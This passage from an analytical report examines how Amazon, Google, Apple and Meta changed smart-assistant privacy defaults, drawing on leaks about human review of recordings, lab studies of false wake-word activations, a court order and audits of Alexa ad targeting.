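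In February 2026, Amazon opened Alexa+ to everyone in the US. It is included with Prime and costs $19.99 a month without it, though non-members can use a free chat version on the web and in the app (Amazon, 2026). An update in July added smart home functions, outside services and ways to pay (Wilmot, 2026). In August, Amazon gave Alexa+ to all US owners of its Fire TV devices (Rao, 2026). Japan became the thirteenth country to get it on 29 October, and Amazon plans to add more than ten others in 2027 (Amazon, 2026). The ledger does not count new countries or new groups of customers as widenings, except when Amazon moved existing users to Alexa+ without asking them, because that changed what the speakers they already had could do.

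Amazon says that people talk to the new Alexa two to three times more. This could be because people use an assistant more when it works, as the trust hypothesis predicts, or because an assistant that asks questions back gives people more to answer. The number of users is even weaker evidence for the hypothesis, because when a company upgrades people automatically, its user count includes some who never chose the upgrade.

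### Eyes, breath and a microphone to wear

Most recently, new hardware has expanded what smart speakers can capture. The Echo Studio with Home Camera, on sale since 28 October 2026, differs from the existing speaker only in its camera, which adds $30 to the price, according to Kerns (2026) in *Amazon's new Echo Studio speaker is also a home surveillance camera*. The camera lets the owner check on the room from a phone. Amazon still sells the version without a camera. Popa (2026) reported in *Amazon puts a camera in Echo Studio so Alexa can see* that a button turns off the microphones and the camera, and that an indicator shows when images are going to the cloud.

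Amazon announced an alarm clock, the Echo Time, the same day. It has no camera, but if its owner opts in, it can use ultrasound to sense her breathing and wake her at a suitable moment.

These expansions are about as fair to the buyer as any. Someone who pays $30 more for a product with "Camera" in its name knows what has changed and can compare it with one that has no camera. But only the buyer has consented, not other people in the home, such as a babysitter.

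The new Echo Dot, also released that day, has a chip for running AI on the device. Amazon says the chip improves conversation detection and filters out background noise, but does not mention using it to restore the option to keep recordings at home.

Amazon bought Bee, a startup that made an always-listening bracelet, in July 2025. On 15 October 2026 it introduced the $75 Bee Frontier, a wearable, and the $100 Bee Eclipse, which clips to the back of a phone, according to Slashdot's *Amazon Launches New Bee 'Personal AI' Devices That Listen to Conversations* (2026). A Bee captures much more than an Echo, which waits for a wake word. When switched on, a Bee processes the conversation around it and turns it into summaries, reminders and to-do lists.

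Amazon (2026) says that Bee deletes audio as soon as it has processed it and never stores it. This is stricter than the Echo's default for keeping audio. But Bee is designed to remember what people said, so it keeps the content as text, which the user can delete. Deleting the audio may do little to reassure a user's friend who doesn't want her medical news on Amazon's servers.

The ledger includes the connections that Amazon announced with the new models. A user can link Bee to Alexa+ and ask for a summary of a meeting, or link it to Amazon.com, which can then recommend products that came up in conversation. Amazon gives the example of a person who might forget the dish soap she said she would buy. Eric Hal Schwartz's *TechRadar* article *Amazon's new Bee AI device* calls the shopping link "deeply unsettling" in its headline. The link is opt-in, and some people will like it, but it widens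 what the company may use people's words for, because remarks to a friend can now help to sell things.

Bee also connects to Gmail and Outlook. It can listen to a meeting and then draft a follow-up email, which an assistant with access only to email can't do.

People recorded by Amazon's Bee wearable depend on the wearer to ask their permission. Bee prompts its user to get permission from others on a call each time a recording starts, and a light shows that the device is on. In *Amazon’s new Bee AI devices have a bystander problem* (Bishop, 2026), Jeff Williams, a former security engineer at Amazon's cloud business, objects that the prompt and the light reach the wearer, not the people being recorded. Amazon pointed to those reminders and to a function that switches Bee off automatically, but neither lets the other person refuse directly.

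### Google changed what happens to people who do nothing

Google also faced criticism over human review in 2019, but it responded by requiring users to opt in again if they wanted it to keep saving their recordings. It told people whose Assistant recordings it had been saving about the change by email in August 2020. Since then, Google has saved audio from its assistant only for users who turn the setting on.

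Amazon and Google thus ended up with similar settings but opposite defaults. Both let users choose whether their recordings are saved, but if a user ignores the emails and never opens the app, Amazon saves her recordings and Google doesn't. In the experiments pooled by Jachimowicz and colleagues, differences in defaults like this one changed what many people ended up with.

Google's change narrowed a default for existing users, which makes it the best evidence so far against a strict ratchet, where permissions only ever widen. It is weak evidence against the more cautious claim that companies narrow permissions only under pressure, because the pressure had begun a year earlier.

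Google is now replacing Assistant on its speakers and displays with Gemini for Home, which uses its newer AI models. It announced the change in August 2025 and began that October with US users who asked for early access. Amazon also started its move to a more capable assistant with volunteers. As Prime members discovered, early access is a poor guide to the default a company will set once it wants everyone on the new system.

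### Counting the changes

The ledger covers Alexa and the products Amazon has connected to it. Each change appears under the dimension it affects most.

| Date | Change | Dimension | Direction | User's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Amazon announces Hunches, which suggest actions based on household patterns | Use | Wider | Opt-out |
| 14 May 2019 | Guard listens for alarms and breaking glass | Capture | Wider | Opt-in |
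| 2019 | Users can delete recordings by command, or automatically after 3 or 18 months | Retention | Narrower | Opt-in |
| August 2019 | Users can refuse human review | Access | Narrower | Opt-in |
| 2020 | Users can choose to save no recordings | Retention | Narrower | Opt-in |
| 25 January 2021 | Alexa can act on Hunches without asking | Action | Wider | Opt-in |
| 8 June 2021 | Sidewalk shares owners' internet connections | Action | Wider | Opt-out |
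| 28 September 2021 | Amazon announces on-device processing | Capture | Narrower | Opt-in |
| March 2025 | Alexa+ early access begins | Action | Wider | Opt-in |
| 28 March 2025 | "Do Not Send Voice Recordings" ends | Capture | Wider | None |
| By 2026 | Joining Alexa+ turns on Follow-Up Mode | Capture | Wider | Opt-out |
| December 2025 to January 2026 | Amazon starts moving Prime members to Alexa+ | Action | Wider | Opt-out |
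| July 2026 | Alexa+ gains outside services and ways to pay | Action | Wider | Unclear |
| 15 October 2026 | Bee connects to Alexa+ and Amazon.com | Use | Wider | Opt-in |
| 28 October 2026 | Echo Studio gains a camera version | Capture | Wider | Opt-in |
| 28 October 2026 | Echo Time can sense breathing | Capture | Wider | Opt-in |

Twelve of the sixteen changes are widenings and four are narrowings. By the end of 2021 there had been four of each, and all eight changes since then have been widenings.

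Six of the twelve widenings were opt-in, so users agreed to a good part of the growth. But all four narrowings were opt-in as well. A Prime member who bought an Echo in 2018 and never opened the settings could by now have Hunches, Sidewalk, Alexa+ and Follow-Up Mode, but would have none of the four privacy options.

The totals should not carry much weight, because sleep sensing in one alarm clock counts as much as the upgrade of Prime members. Someone else could also reasonably split the deletion tools into two rows or leave out hardware that people have to buy. Without that hardware (Bee, the camera and the alarm clock), the count would be nine to four, and five to zero since 2021, which changes the ratio but leaves the direction the same.

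Amazon narrowed retention and access after the backlash of 2019, and no later change in the ledger widened either. This is only weak evidence against a ratchet on those dimensions, because the settings are off by default. It also doesn't show the cycle that the exposure hypothesis predicts. Capture is the only dimension on which Amazon later reversed a retreat, and the scandal before that retreat was mainly about who could hear the recordings. Action only widened, which fits the feature hypothesis, since an assistant needs permission to book taxis before it can offer that feature.

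Announcements give a biased picture of these changes. Companies publicise new features and privacy settings but have little reason to publicise changes to defaults. That is why Follow-Up Mode has only an approximate date and the automatic actions in Hunches have none. The ledger also has no entries between September 2021 and March 2025, though Amazon is unlikely to have changed nothing in those three and a half years. Announcements can also be edited later. In September 2026, seven months after the US release of Alexa+, Amazon revised its article on the release to describe the subscription tiers better.

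The dates in the ledger show when Amazon offered each setting, but not what happened to users' recordings afterwards. The US government later alleged that Amazon had kept some data that users had asked it to delete, and the ledger can't show whether that was true.

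## What leaks and insiders revealed about human review

The ledger has no entry for the start of human review. Amazon said on its website that it used requests to train Alexa's speech recognition, but Digital Trends pointed out that most people probably assumed only computers did this. The Belgian broadcaster VRT NWS reported in *Google employees are eavesdropping, even in your living room* that Google's terms didn't mention that people might listen. The public learned about human review in 2019, mostly from the reviewers.

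### Why companies had people listen

Speech recognition software learns from recordings paired with correct transcripts. It can't reliably write those transcripts itself, because a program that mistakes "Austin" for "Boston" will write "Boston". In *The ‘Less Sexy Side’ of A.I* (Newcomb, 2019), Nico Acosta of the software company Twilio calls human transcription the normal way to train a speech engine. Richard Ford, chief scientist at the security firm Forcepoint, adds that the best recordings come from real use, with barking dogs and people who change their minds. He says companies could instead pay people who agree to share their data, but he suspects that truly realistic data has to come from ordinary customers. The need for realistic data is a good reason to use recordings from real homes, but it doesn't justify doing so without the knowledge of the people in them.

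VRT NWS described the work at Google, based on three sources. When the software had difficulty with a command, Google put the clip on a list in an online tool. A reviewer played the clip and corrected the automatic transcript, down to each cough and audible comma. She also noted whether the speaker was a man, a woman or a child. Google had replaced the user's name with a serial number. But if the reviewer didn't know how to spell a surname or the name of a firm, she had to look it up on Google or Facebook, and often found out who was speaking.

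Apple called its human review "grading". Reviewers checked whether Siri, its voice assistant, had heard a request correctly and responded suitably, and whether the user had meant to wake it, according to Apple's *Improving Siri’s privacy protections* (2019). They had to listen to some accidental recordings because one purpose of the review was to identify them.

### Three disclosures in four months

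Bloomberg's *Amazon Workers Are Listening to What You Tell Alexa*, published in April 2019, drew on seven people who had worked on the programme, according to Mobile Marketing Magazine's *Amazon listens in to Alexa recordings to “improve the customer experience”*. They described a team of employees and contractors in places such as Boston, Costa Rica, India and Romania. Two workers in Bucharest said that a reviewer could get through as many as 1,000 clips in a nine-hour shift, or one about every 32 seconds without breaks.

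The two workers called the job "mostly mundane", but reviewers also heard a woman singing in the shower and a child screaming for help. Amazon told Newcomb that reviewers heard "an extremely small number" of interactions and could not identify the customers. The second claim is doubtful, because a screenshot that Bloomberg saw showed the customer's first name, an account number and the device's serial number, though no home address. Some reviewers could also see a customer's location, according to *Apple, Google, and Amazon May Have Violated Your Privacy* (Drozdiak and Turner, 2019).

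In July, VRT NWS went further and reported on the recordings themselves. After the Amazon story, a man who worked for a Google subcontractor had shown its reporters the review system, and they listened to more than 1,000 Dutch-language clips. Some contained addresses, so the reporters could find the speakers and play the clips to them. One couple recognised the voices of their son and grandchild.

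In 153 of the clips, the reporters heard no "Okay Google". These included bedroom conversations, arguments, parents talking to their children and business calls. One source had transcribed a clip of a woman who was clearly in distress. Reviewers had no clear guidelines for such cases and received specific instructions only about account numbers and passwords.

Google confirmed in *More information about our processes to safeguard speech data* that it used reviewers, and said it would take action over the leak. It said the clips were not linked to user accounts and that it told reviewers not to transcribe background conversations. That may well have been its policy, but reviewers still had to hear a conversation before deciding not to transcribe it. The leak also showed that a reviewer could take a thousand recordings out of a system that Google said had "a wide range of safeguards".

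The Guardian's report on Siri followed on 26 July. According to Silicon Republic's summary, an anonymous whistleblower said that contractors heard medical details, drug deals and couples having sex, often because Siri had started by accident. Some clips came with contacts, locations and app data, according to Engadget's *Apple contractors frequently hear sensitive info in Siri recordings* (2019). Apple replied that it did not link requests to a user's Apple ID, and that reviewers worked in secure facilities under strict confidentiality rules, as quoted in Slashdot's *Apple Contractors 'Regularly Hear Confidential Details' on Siri Recordings, Report Says* (2019). But the whistleblower said there was "not much vetting of who works there", according to Harding's *Apple and Google Suspend Listening to Audio Recorded by Virtual Assistants* (2019).

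All three companies confirmed that human review existed, so that claim doesn't depend on anonymous sources. How often reviewers heard something intimate is much less certain. People remember a scream better than a request for the weather, and journalists are more likely to report it. Reviewers could also hear disturbing clips "regularly" even if such clips were very rare. A reviewer who hears 1,000 clips a shift for 200 shifts a year hears 200,000 clips. If only one in 10,000 were disturbing, she would still hear 20 a year, or more than one a month.

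### How many users a small share can reach

All three companies defended themselves by saying that people heard very little of the audio. Google said people reviewed around 0.2% of clips. Apple told the Guardian that it used less than 1% of daily Siri activations for review, and a month later it said the share was less than 0.2% of requests.

These figures are probably accurate, but they count requests, while a user may care more about whether a stranger has ever heard her. Someone who makes ten requests a day makes 3,650 a year. If reviewers hear 0.2% of them, they hear about seven. Even for someone who makes one request a day, the chance that reviewers hear at least one within a year is

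1 − 0.998^365 ≈ 52%.

This assumes the company picks clips at random and reviews the same share all year. Apple gave only an upper limit, so its users' chances were lower than this. Google seems to have favoured clips that were difficult for its software, so a user with a strong accent or a noisy kitchen may have had more clips reviewed than other users. Even so, a company can truthfully say it reviews one request in 500 while its reviewers hear a large share of its regular users.

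The share of recordings reviewed also doesn't limit how many people could have listened. The FTC's later allegation about staff access to Alexa recordings concerned everyone who could open a file, whether or not reviewing was their job.

### Why 153 in 1,000 is not an error rate

The leaked clips were not a random sample of what Google Assistant recorded, so the VRT figures don't establish that about 15% of Google's recordings were accidental. The way Google chose clips for review could easily have produced a figure this high. Android Authority (2019) nevertheless drew a similar conclusion, giving VRT's count as 135 instead of 153 and writing that false activations may happen "around 10 percent of the time".

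For example, suppose a company stores 100,000 recordings, of which 2,000 are accidental. A half-heard argument is harder to interpret than "set a timer", so suppose the software sends reviewers 1.7% of accidental recordings and 0.17% of real commands. Reviewers would then receive 34 accidental recordings and about 167 real commands. Together these are about 0.2% of all recordings, matching the figure Google gave. Accidental recordings would make up 17% of the clips reviewers receive, compared with 2% of all recordings.

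The numbers are invented, and the bias could also go the other way. Google says that Assistant deletes audio immediately if it detects that it was activated by accident, so those recordings would never have reached a reviewer or appeared in the leak. The leaked clips are also only in Dutch, and the leaker may have picked the more striking ones.

Even a perfect sample of stored recordings would not show how often a smart speaker wakes by mistake. That also requires knowing how long the speaker was on and how much people talked near it. If a household rarely uses its speaker but leaves the television on, a large share of its recordings could be accidental, even if there are only a few each week.

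The 153 clips do prove the narrower claims that Google's devices recorded private conversations without the command, that those recordings reached people working for Google, and that a listener could sometimes identify the speakers from what they said. A single clip could prove most of this, so how the sample came about matters little for these claims.

### What the companies changed, and what they kept

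Bloomberg had already reported in April that Apple and Google used human reviewers too, but each company suspended review only after people who worked on its own assistant had talked to the press. Google stopped in mid-July and Apple about a week after the Guardian's story. Amazon began letting users opt out late on 2 August, almost four months after the first report about Alexa and just after the other two suspensions became public. By then Hamburg's privacy regulator had opened a proceeding against Google, so the companies faced regulatory pressure as well as bad press.

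Apple went furthest, apologising on 28 August 2019 and saying it would stop keeping audio by default, review audio only from users who opted in, and let only its own employees listen. Google announced its new rules in September in *Doing more to protect your privacy with the Assistant*. It said that it stored no audio by default, and that even users who had turned storage on would have to confirm that choice before reviewers could resume listening to their clips. In its 2020 email, Google applied the same approach to storing recordings.

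| Company | If the user does nothing | Who may listen | What stayed in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | Apple keeps no audio | Apple's employees, if the user opts in | Apple still uses transcripts to improve Siri |
| Google | Reviewers hear nothing | Google's "language experts", if the user confirms the setting | Review of about 0.2% of clips, from users who agree |
| Amazon | Amazon keeps the audio and reviewers may hear it | Employees and contractors, unless the user opts out | Review by default |

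Amazon's August opt-out may partly have been a clearer explanation of an existing setting. Newcomb had reported in April that users could stop Amazon from training on their raw recordings by turning off "Help Develop New Features". Drozdiak and Turner reported that a spokesman for the Hamburg regulator doubted that an opt-out was enough to make the review lawful.

As part of its change, Apple promised that only employees would listen to audio, but it did not promise that only employees would read the transcripts.

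None of the three companies solved the problem of visitors' consent. If a host opts in to human review, reviewers may also hear guests, who have no setting of their own. Apple's plan to delete recordings from accidental triggers and Google's efforts to keep such clips out of review help a little, but a guest who talks over a genuine command is still in the recording.

These events fit the exposure hypothesis. Apple's change is better evidence against a strict ratchet than Google's, because it came earlier and narrowed retention, access and use together, even for people who never opened the settings. But both companies acted under pressure.

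### Meta's glasses and the reviewers in Nairobi

In February 2026, the Swedish newspapers Svenska Dagbladet and Göteborgs-Posten reported that contractors in Nairobi, Kenya, were reviewing private footage from Meta's Ray-Ban smart glasses. The contractors worked for Sama, an outsourcing company that labelled images, video and speech for Meta. The glasses have microphones and a camera, so wearers can ask Meta's AI assistant about what is in front of them.

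Workers reviewing footage from Meta's AI glasses told newspapers that they had seen people undressing, using the toilet and having sex, as well as bank cards that wearers had filmed by accident, according to The Decoder's *Meta sends private AI glasses footage to Kenya with few safeguards*. They also read transcripts to check the assistant's answers, some of which were from conversations about crimes or protests. One worker doubted that the people in the videos knew, "because if they knew they wouldn't be recording" (Fortune, 2026).

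Part of the explanation may be the old problem of false activation. UploadVR says a question such as "Hey Meta, what kind of plant is this?" makes the glasses take a picture. If the software mishears something else as "Hey Meta", the glasses can take a picture nobody asked for. In the US and Canada, a feature for continuous conversation with the assistant can also capture video clips. A smart speaker activated by mistake in a bathroom records only sound, but glasses may also record whoever is in the mirror.

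It isn't clear how much of the footage was recorded this way. Kleanthi Sardeli of the privacy group NOYB suspects that other wearers started the assistant on purpose without realising the camera was on. Reports differ on what users had agreed to. Fortune attributed the footage to people who had opted in to sharing data for AI training. The Decoder reads Meta's terms as requiring active consent before Meta stores voice recordings to improve its products, but not before the assistant processes images and sometimes video, which Meta may share with outside firms. Users can't turn that processing off.

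Former Meta employees in the US told the newspapers that software blurs faces before reviewers see the footage. One said the software sometimes misses faces, especially in poor light, which supports the Nairobi workers' accounts of seeing faces they could recognise. This is better evidence than the same complaint from another reviewer, because it comes from a different part of the system.

Meta confirmed the practice in general terms. A spokesperson told Hong (*‘Feeding the beast’*, 2026) that Meta may review what people share with its AI to improve its products, "the same way as many other companies", and that it filters the data to protect privacy. The comparison is fair for the review work itself. But since 2019, Apple and Google have allowed review of recordings from their assistants only if the user agrees, so Meta's approach to consent is closer to Amazon's.

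Less than two months after the investigation, Meta ended its contract with Sama, saying that Sama did not meet its standards. On 16 April, Sama announced that it would make 1,108 employees redundant and said that it had tried to persuade Meta to stay, according to Kimani's *Samasource to fire 1,108 employees* (2026). The employees had six days' notice, according to WeeTracker's *Kenyan Data Workers Who Flagged Meta Smart Glasses Sex Videos Fired* (2026). Perrigo's *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* (2026) reports that Sama told its creditors in November that it was closing down.

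The timing makes it look as if the workers lost their jobs because some of them had talked, but it doesn't prove this, since a client might also drop a contractor after learning of real failures there. Either way, ending the contract did not narrow anyone's permissions. The work can move to another firm, and in September Meta was still defending the review of users' data.

What happened to Sama's staff may also affect how much the public hears in future. They had signed extensive nondisclosure agreements, and Sama filmed its offices and banned personal phones. Such rules protect users, because a reviewer without a phone can't easily copy a video of someone undressing, but they also make it harder for reviewers to prove what they have seen. A company with no leaks may have no reviewers, or its reviewers may just be afraid of losing their jobs.

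### Where the lawsuits and inquiries stand

Buyers of the glasses first sued Meta in a federal court in California in March 2026. They allege that Meta advertised the glasses as "designed for privacy, controlled by you" while sending recordings to contractors. An amended complaint of 31 August added people who had never worn the glasses but had been recorded by them. According to Hong, the plaintiffs argue that even a bystander who notices the glasses and agrees to the recording can't have agreed to review by strangers overseas, because nobody told her about it. Meta says it will fight the claims, and no court has ruled on whether they are true.

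In this argument, permission to record someone is separate from permission to access or use the recording, though the two are easy to confuse. A friend who smiles for the camera has agreed only to be recorded, and the indicator light on the glasses shows her, at most, that recording is happening.

In September, over 70 people who had used Meta's smart glasses sued over intimate footage, according to MediaPost's *Lawsuits Mount Over Meta's Smart Glasses* (2026). In a separate proposed class action, a user alleges that his glasses recorded conversations even though he had not said the trigger words, according to Law360's *Meta Glasses Record Convos Without Being Asked, Suit Says*. Two Democratic senators have opened an inquiry, and regulators in Britain and Kenya are investigating, according to Law360's *Meta Faces Senate Inquiry Over AI Glasses Privacy Risks* and The Next Web's *Meta cancelled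 the contract*.

Hamburg's regulator examined the glasses themselves, so its findings depend less on what insiders or Meta say. *Hamburg regulator finds Ray-Ban Meta glasses expose bystanders without consent* (Rijo, 2026) reports that it found no active facial recognition. The regulator also concluded that Meta can't justify training AI on the footage by consent or by "legitimate interest", a legal ground that lets a company use personal data without consent if its reasons outweigh the interests of the people affected. *EDPB says smart glasses makers can't rely on wearers* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the EDPB took the position in October that makers of smart glasses can't leave it to wearers to warn bystanders. Amazon's Bee wearable raises the same issue because it prompts its user to ask other people for permission.

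Belgium, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Spain have asked for a common European position on the risks of smart glasses. But EU member states also back changes to data protection law that would recognise legitimate interest as a basis for AI training and remove the unconditional right to object, according to *EU Privacy Overhaul Could Let Meta Use Smart Glasses Footage* (Soares, 2026). If those changes pass, Meta could have a firmer legal basis for training on footage from smart glasses than it had when the workers in Nairobi described that footage.

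## What measurements of devices and data flows found

The leaked clips showed that smart speakers sometimes recorded private conversations by accident, but not how often. To find out, two research teams played speech near smart speakers for days and logged each time one activated. Other researchers studied what Amazon learns from intentional commands. Nearly all of these experiments predate Amazon's announcement of Alexa+, so they tested older speakers and software.

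### How often speakers woke by mistake

Dubois, Kolcun and colleagues (2020), in *When Speakers Are All Ears*, tested smart speakers with television because it offers hundreds of voices and comes with subtitles. They played 134 hours of Netflix series, about a million words, twice to seven speakers in Boston and twice to the six speakers on sale in London. A camera filmed the lights on the speakers. When a speaker lit up, the researchers checked the subtitles and ignored the event if a character had said the wake word.

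In Boston, the two worst speakers woke by mistake about 0.4 times per hour of television, according to Dubois and colleagues' published summary. They were the Invoke, which ran Microsoft's assistant Cortana, and a second-generation Echo Dot that responded to "Echo". The study's best-known figure, 0.95 times an hour, is a peak that this Echo Dot reached during one series, *Riverdale*.

In *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?* (2020), Schönherr, Golla and colleagues tested 11 speakers from eight manufacturers for accidental activations, in a soundproof chamber with light sensors taped over the indicator lights. They prepared 13 sets of audio, each about 24 hours long, from television series, news broadcasts and recordings used to train speech recognition, and played each set twice. If a speaker woke, they replayed the scene ten times to confirm the activation, and two people checked that nobody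 had said the wake word or a related word such as "Alexander".

| Wake word | False activations in 13 days of audio | Hours of audio per false activation |
|---|---|---|
| Cortana | 198 | 1.6 |
| Alexa | 100 | 3.1 |
| Computer (Amazon) | 80 | 3.9 |
| Amazon | 67 | 4.7 |
| Echo | 43 | 7.3 |
| OK Google or Hey Google | 23 | 14 |
| Hey Siri | 9 | 35 |

These rates and the Boston figure of 0.4 may be up to double the true values, because each scene counts once even though the speakers had two chances to react to it.

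Both teams found Cortana the most prone to false activations, but their results for Apple's HomePod differed. It was among the worst speakers in the Boston study, with 51 false activations in 134 hours, and the best of the English-language speakers in the other. This may be partly because Schönherr and colleagues dropped any activation that did not recur in ten replays, and the HomePod's tended not to recur. Apple may also have improved its software between the two tests. Either way, these studies are a poor basis for choosing a brand.

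The mistakes often came from phrases that sound like wake words. "A lesson" woke Alexa and "a city" woke Siri, although a car horn in *The Simpsons* also woke Alexa. Dubois and colleagues found that unclear speech, including the Spanish dialogue in *Narcos*, caused more mistakes. They suggest that people who do not speak English clearly, or who sit far from the device, may be more likely to be recorded by accident.

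Most false activations in their study appeared in fewer than a quarter of the repeats. Owners therefore can't easily learn which phrases to avoid, because a phrase that wakes the speaker once may not wake it again. The Echo Dots also woke less often when the researchers replayed the same scenes months later. The researchers suspected that Amazon's software was adapting to the audio it received, perhaps by building voice profiles, but they couldn't confirm this. If they are right, accidental recordings fell because the software had learned more about the people it recorded.

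### How long they recorded, and whether they always do

The median false activation lasted four seconds or less, depending on the speaker. One in ten lasted at least ten seconds on the HomePod, nine seconds on Google's speaker and eight seconds on the Echo Dot whose wake word was "Echo". Ten seconds is long enough to record a medical diagnosis or much of an argument. The longest activation lasted 43 seconds, but Dubois and colleagues treated such cases as outliers because each occurred in only one experiment.

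How much audio a speaker sends after a false activation depends heavily on a second check, in which the company's servers test the recording for the wake word. Schönherr and colleagues found that when Amazon's servers rejected the wake word, the Echo stopped sending audio within one or two seconds. When the servers wrongly accepted it, the Echo could easily send ten seconds or more. For many of the wake words, the servers wrongly accepted about half of the false activations. Microsoft's servers accepted only eight of Cortana's nearly 200. A speaker that often activates by mistake may therefore send less conversation than one that rarely does.

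Neither team found evidence that these speakers record constantly. In Boston, the speakers' lights almost perfectly matched the recordings listed in users' Amazon and Google accounts. The researchers found only four activations missing from the accounts, and in three of them the speaker appeared to have sent audio.

Schönherr and colleagues have stronger evidence about Amazon, because they broke into a first-generation Echo and decrypted its traffic. The Echo scored its confidence that it had heard the wake word from 0 to 1, and started sending audio if the score was above 0.57, or above 0.43 while it was playing music or in a call. It treated scores between 0.1 and the threshold as near misses and did not upload those sounds. It sent microphone audio only while its light was on. These findings independently support Amazon's description of how a speaker waits for its wake word.

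The researchers decrypted traffic from only one Echo model, running software from October 2019, and a later update could change what an Echo sends. For the other brands, they relied on patterns in encrypted traffic. These gave the same result except for a speaker from the Chinese company Xiaomi, which seemed to upload near misses without turning on its light. Dubois and colleagues could not use this method on the HomePod because its background traffic had larger peaks than the traffic from uploading recordings.

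Besides recordings, the Echo sent Amazon information about what it heard. To stop television commercials from waking the device, Amazon had stored 50 audio "fingerprints" on it, mostly of advertisements for Amazon's own products. The Echo periodically reported which ones it had detected. Schönherr and colleagues warned that Amazon could use these reports to work out what people watch, although they did not show that it had. The feature helps users by preventing accidental recordings, but few would guess that it also sends Amazon these reports.

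Neither study measured the accidental recordings that Follow-Up Mode can cause. Dubois and colleagues tested speakers at their factory settings, which left the mode off because it was still opt-in.

### One error in a million decisions

More recent figures come from the March 2026 order in *Garner v. Amazon*, a lawsuit over Alexa recordings. According to the US District Court for the Western District of Washington, an Alexa device decides about 2.4 million times a month whether it has heard its wake word, and about one decision in a million is a false wake. That gives

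2,400,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 2.4 false activations per device per month.

This matches the plaintiffs' evidence of one to three. For 100 million devices, which is roughly how many Amazon said it had sold by 2019, it comes to

100,000,000 × 2.4 = 240 million false activations per month,

or nearly 2.9 billion a year. If each lasted four seconds, the devices would record about 30 years of unintended sound every month. Not all of those devices will be in use, so this is an illustration of scale rather than an estimate.

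"One in a million" sounds better than it should because it counts all of the device's decisions, including many easy ones made in an empty or silent room. At 2.4 false activations a month, that rate implies about 2.4 million decisions in the roughly 2.6 million seconds of a 30-day month, or nearly one per second. The same order also gives a rate of about one false wake in every 100 recordings. Both rates can be true if the device makes about 240 recordings a month, or eight a day, which is plausible for a speaker that people use for timers and music.

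The monthly figure is the most useful of the three for somebody deciding where to put a speaker, but it is an average. According to the order, a household with a member called Alexa, or one that drives a Lexus, could have false wakes every day. Amazon described false wakes internally as "exceedingly rare", but it understood that even with a tiny error rate most people would eventually experience one, so it reasonably declined to call them "very rare" in public.

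One in 100 is also far below the 15% among the VRT clips. Those clips came from Google, but the gap fits the suspicion that the leaked sample overstated how common accidental recordings were.

The laboratory results are harder to reconcile with the court's figures. Suppose a household has the television on near its Echo for four hours a day, or 120 hours a month. At the rate that Schönherr and colleagues measured for "Alexa", the speaker would activate by mistake 19 to 38 times a month, about ten times the average in the order. Most speakers may pick up much less talk than that, Amazon's software may have improved since 2020, or Amazon may leave out false activations that its servers catch. The order does not include Amazon's counting method or the date of the measurement.

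The plaintiffs' total is also puzzling. They estimate hundreds of millions of false wakes since Alexa's launch, but 100 million active devices would produce that many within a few months. Their total may cover only some devices or years. The judge was deciding what could go to trial, so no jury has tested these numbers. I trust the rough size of the monthly average more than the total because two figures in the order support it.

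### What Amazon learned from commands

In *Tracking, Profiling, and Ad Targeting in the Alexa Echo Smart Speaker Ecosystem* (2023), Iqbal, Nikkhah Bahrami and colleagues studied what happens to data from deliberate commands. They could not see inside Amazon's servers, so they created ten artificial users and compared the advertising each one attracted.

Each user had a separate Echo, Amazon account and internet address. Nine users were each assigned an interest, such as fashion, pets or dating. For each interest, the researchers installed 50 popular related skills and had a synthetic voice speak sample commands. The tenth user was a control and used no skills. An automated browser, logged in to each user's Amazon account, then visited 200 websites where it could see how much advertisers bid to show that user an ad. Advertisers usually bid more if they know something about the person.

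The most direct evidence came from the data Amazon held on each user. When the researchers requested it, the file for the fashion user listed fashion, beauty and video entertainment as interests. Amazon's guesses were not always good, such as when a later file for the smart home user included pet supplies. Amazon returned no interests for six of the nine users.

After the spoken commands, six of the nine users also attracted significantly higher bids than the control, with median bids three to five times as high. Installing the skills without speaking to them made no clear difference, which suggests that the commands caused the increase.

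The study's smaller multiples are much better evidence than its better-known finding of bids up to 30 times higher. The 30-fold figure compares the highest bids for the health and fitness user with the control's average. That user's median bid was less than twice the control's, and the overall difference was not statistically significant.

The researchers inferred from the interest files and the bids that Amazon used Alexa commands to target advertising. The inference is strong because the users differed in little except their commands. It is less clear whether other companies received the data. The researchers observed 41 companies matching their cookies with Amazon's, which can help firms recognise the same browser, and these partners bid more than other advertisers for most users. But their average bid was also about three times that of other advertisers for the control user, who had given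 no commands to skills, so they may bid more for everyone.

The audit also doesn't support the popular suspicion that speakers listen to private conversations to choose ads. Its artificial users spoke only to Alexa, and the researchers studied the record of which skills those users chose, not what Amazon did with their voices.

Iqbal and colleagues found nothing in Amazon's privacy documents about using Alexa interactions to target ads. After they released their results in 2022, Amazon revised its Alexa privacy pages to say that it did this. A court later held that Amazon's policies had not concealed the practice. This case counts against the exposure hypothesis, which predicts a partial retreat after a practice is revealed. Amazon responded by describing the practice more clearly, and the study reports no reduction in it.

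A later audit suggests that the practice continued. *Echoes of Privacy* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested Alexa, Google Assistant and Siri in 2023 and 2024. Alexa inferred interests from shopping-type commands every time, but never from general questions. The results for Google were mixed, and the audit found no evidence of such profiling by Siri. The distinction between shopping commands and general questions may be harder to maintain with Alexa+, since a long conversation about a holiday can contain both.

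### What outside skills collected and disclosed

Amazon certifies skills before it publishes them. Its rules forbid skills from collecting details such as bank account numbers, and require them to ask permission before collecting a user's email address, phone number or location. But two papers cited by Iqbal and colleagues found that certification missed violations. *Dangerous Skills Got Certified* (Cheng et al., 2020) showed that skills could break the rules and still pass, and *SkillDetective* (Young et al., 2022) found thousands of published skills that broke them.

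Iqbal and colleagues tested 450 popular skills, using a router that logged where each Echo sent data. Four skills failed to load. The other 446 all contacted Amazon, and 31 also contacted outside companies. Amazon allows only streaming skills to play ads, but six non-streaming skills contacted advertising or tracking services. None of the six played ads, so it is unclear why they contacted these services. The traffic was encrypted, so the researchers could see where it went but not what it contained.

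Only two skills sent data directly to their own developers, but Amazon may have passed data to other skills' developers from its own servers, which a router in the home can't detect. The same problem would affect an audit of an AI agent that reads a linked mailbox from its company's servers, because the email would never pass through the user's home network.

Users therefore depend heavily on what developers disclose, and developers often disclosed very little. Of the 450 skills, 214 linked to a privacy policy, and 188 of those links worked. Of those 188 policies, 129 contained neither "Alexa" nor "Amazon". Many were general policies covering all of a developer's products. A user who wanted to check what a skill did with her data usually had no document that explained it. A missing policy is not evidence of misuse, and some skills, such as one that plays rain sounds, may have nothing to disclose.

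## What users knew, wanted and did

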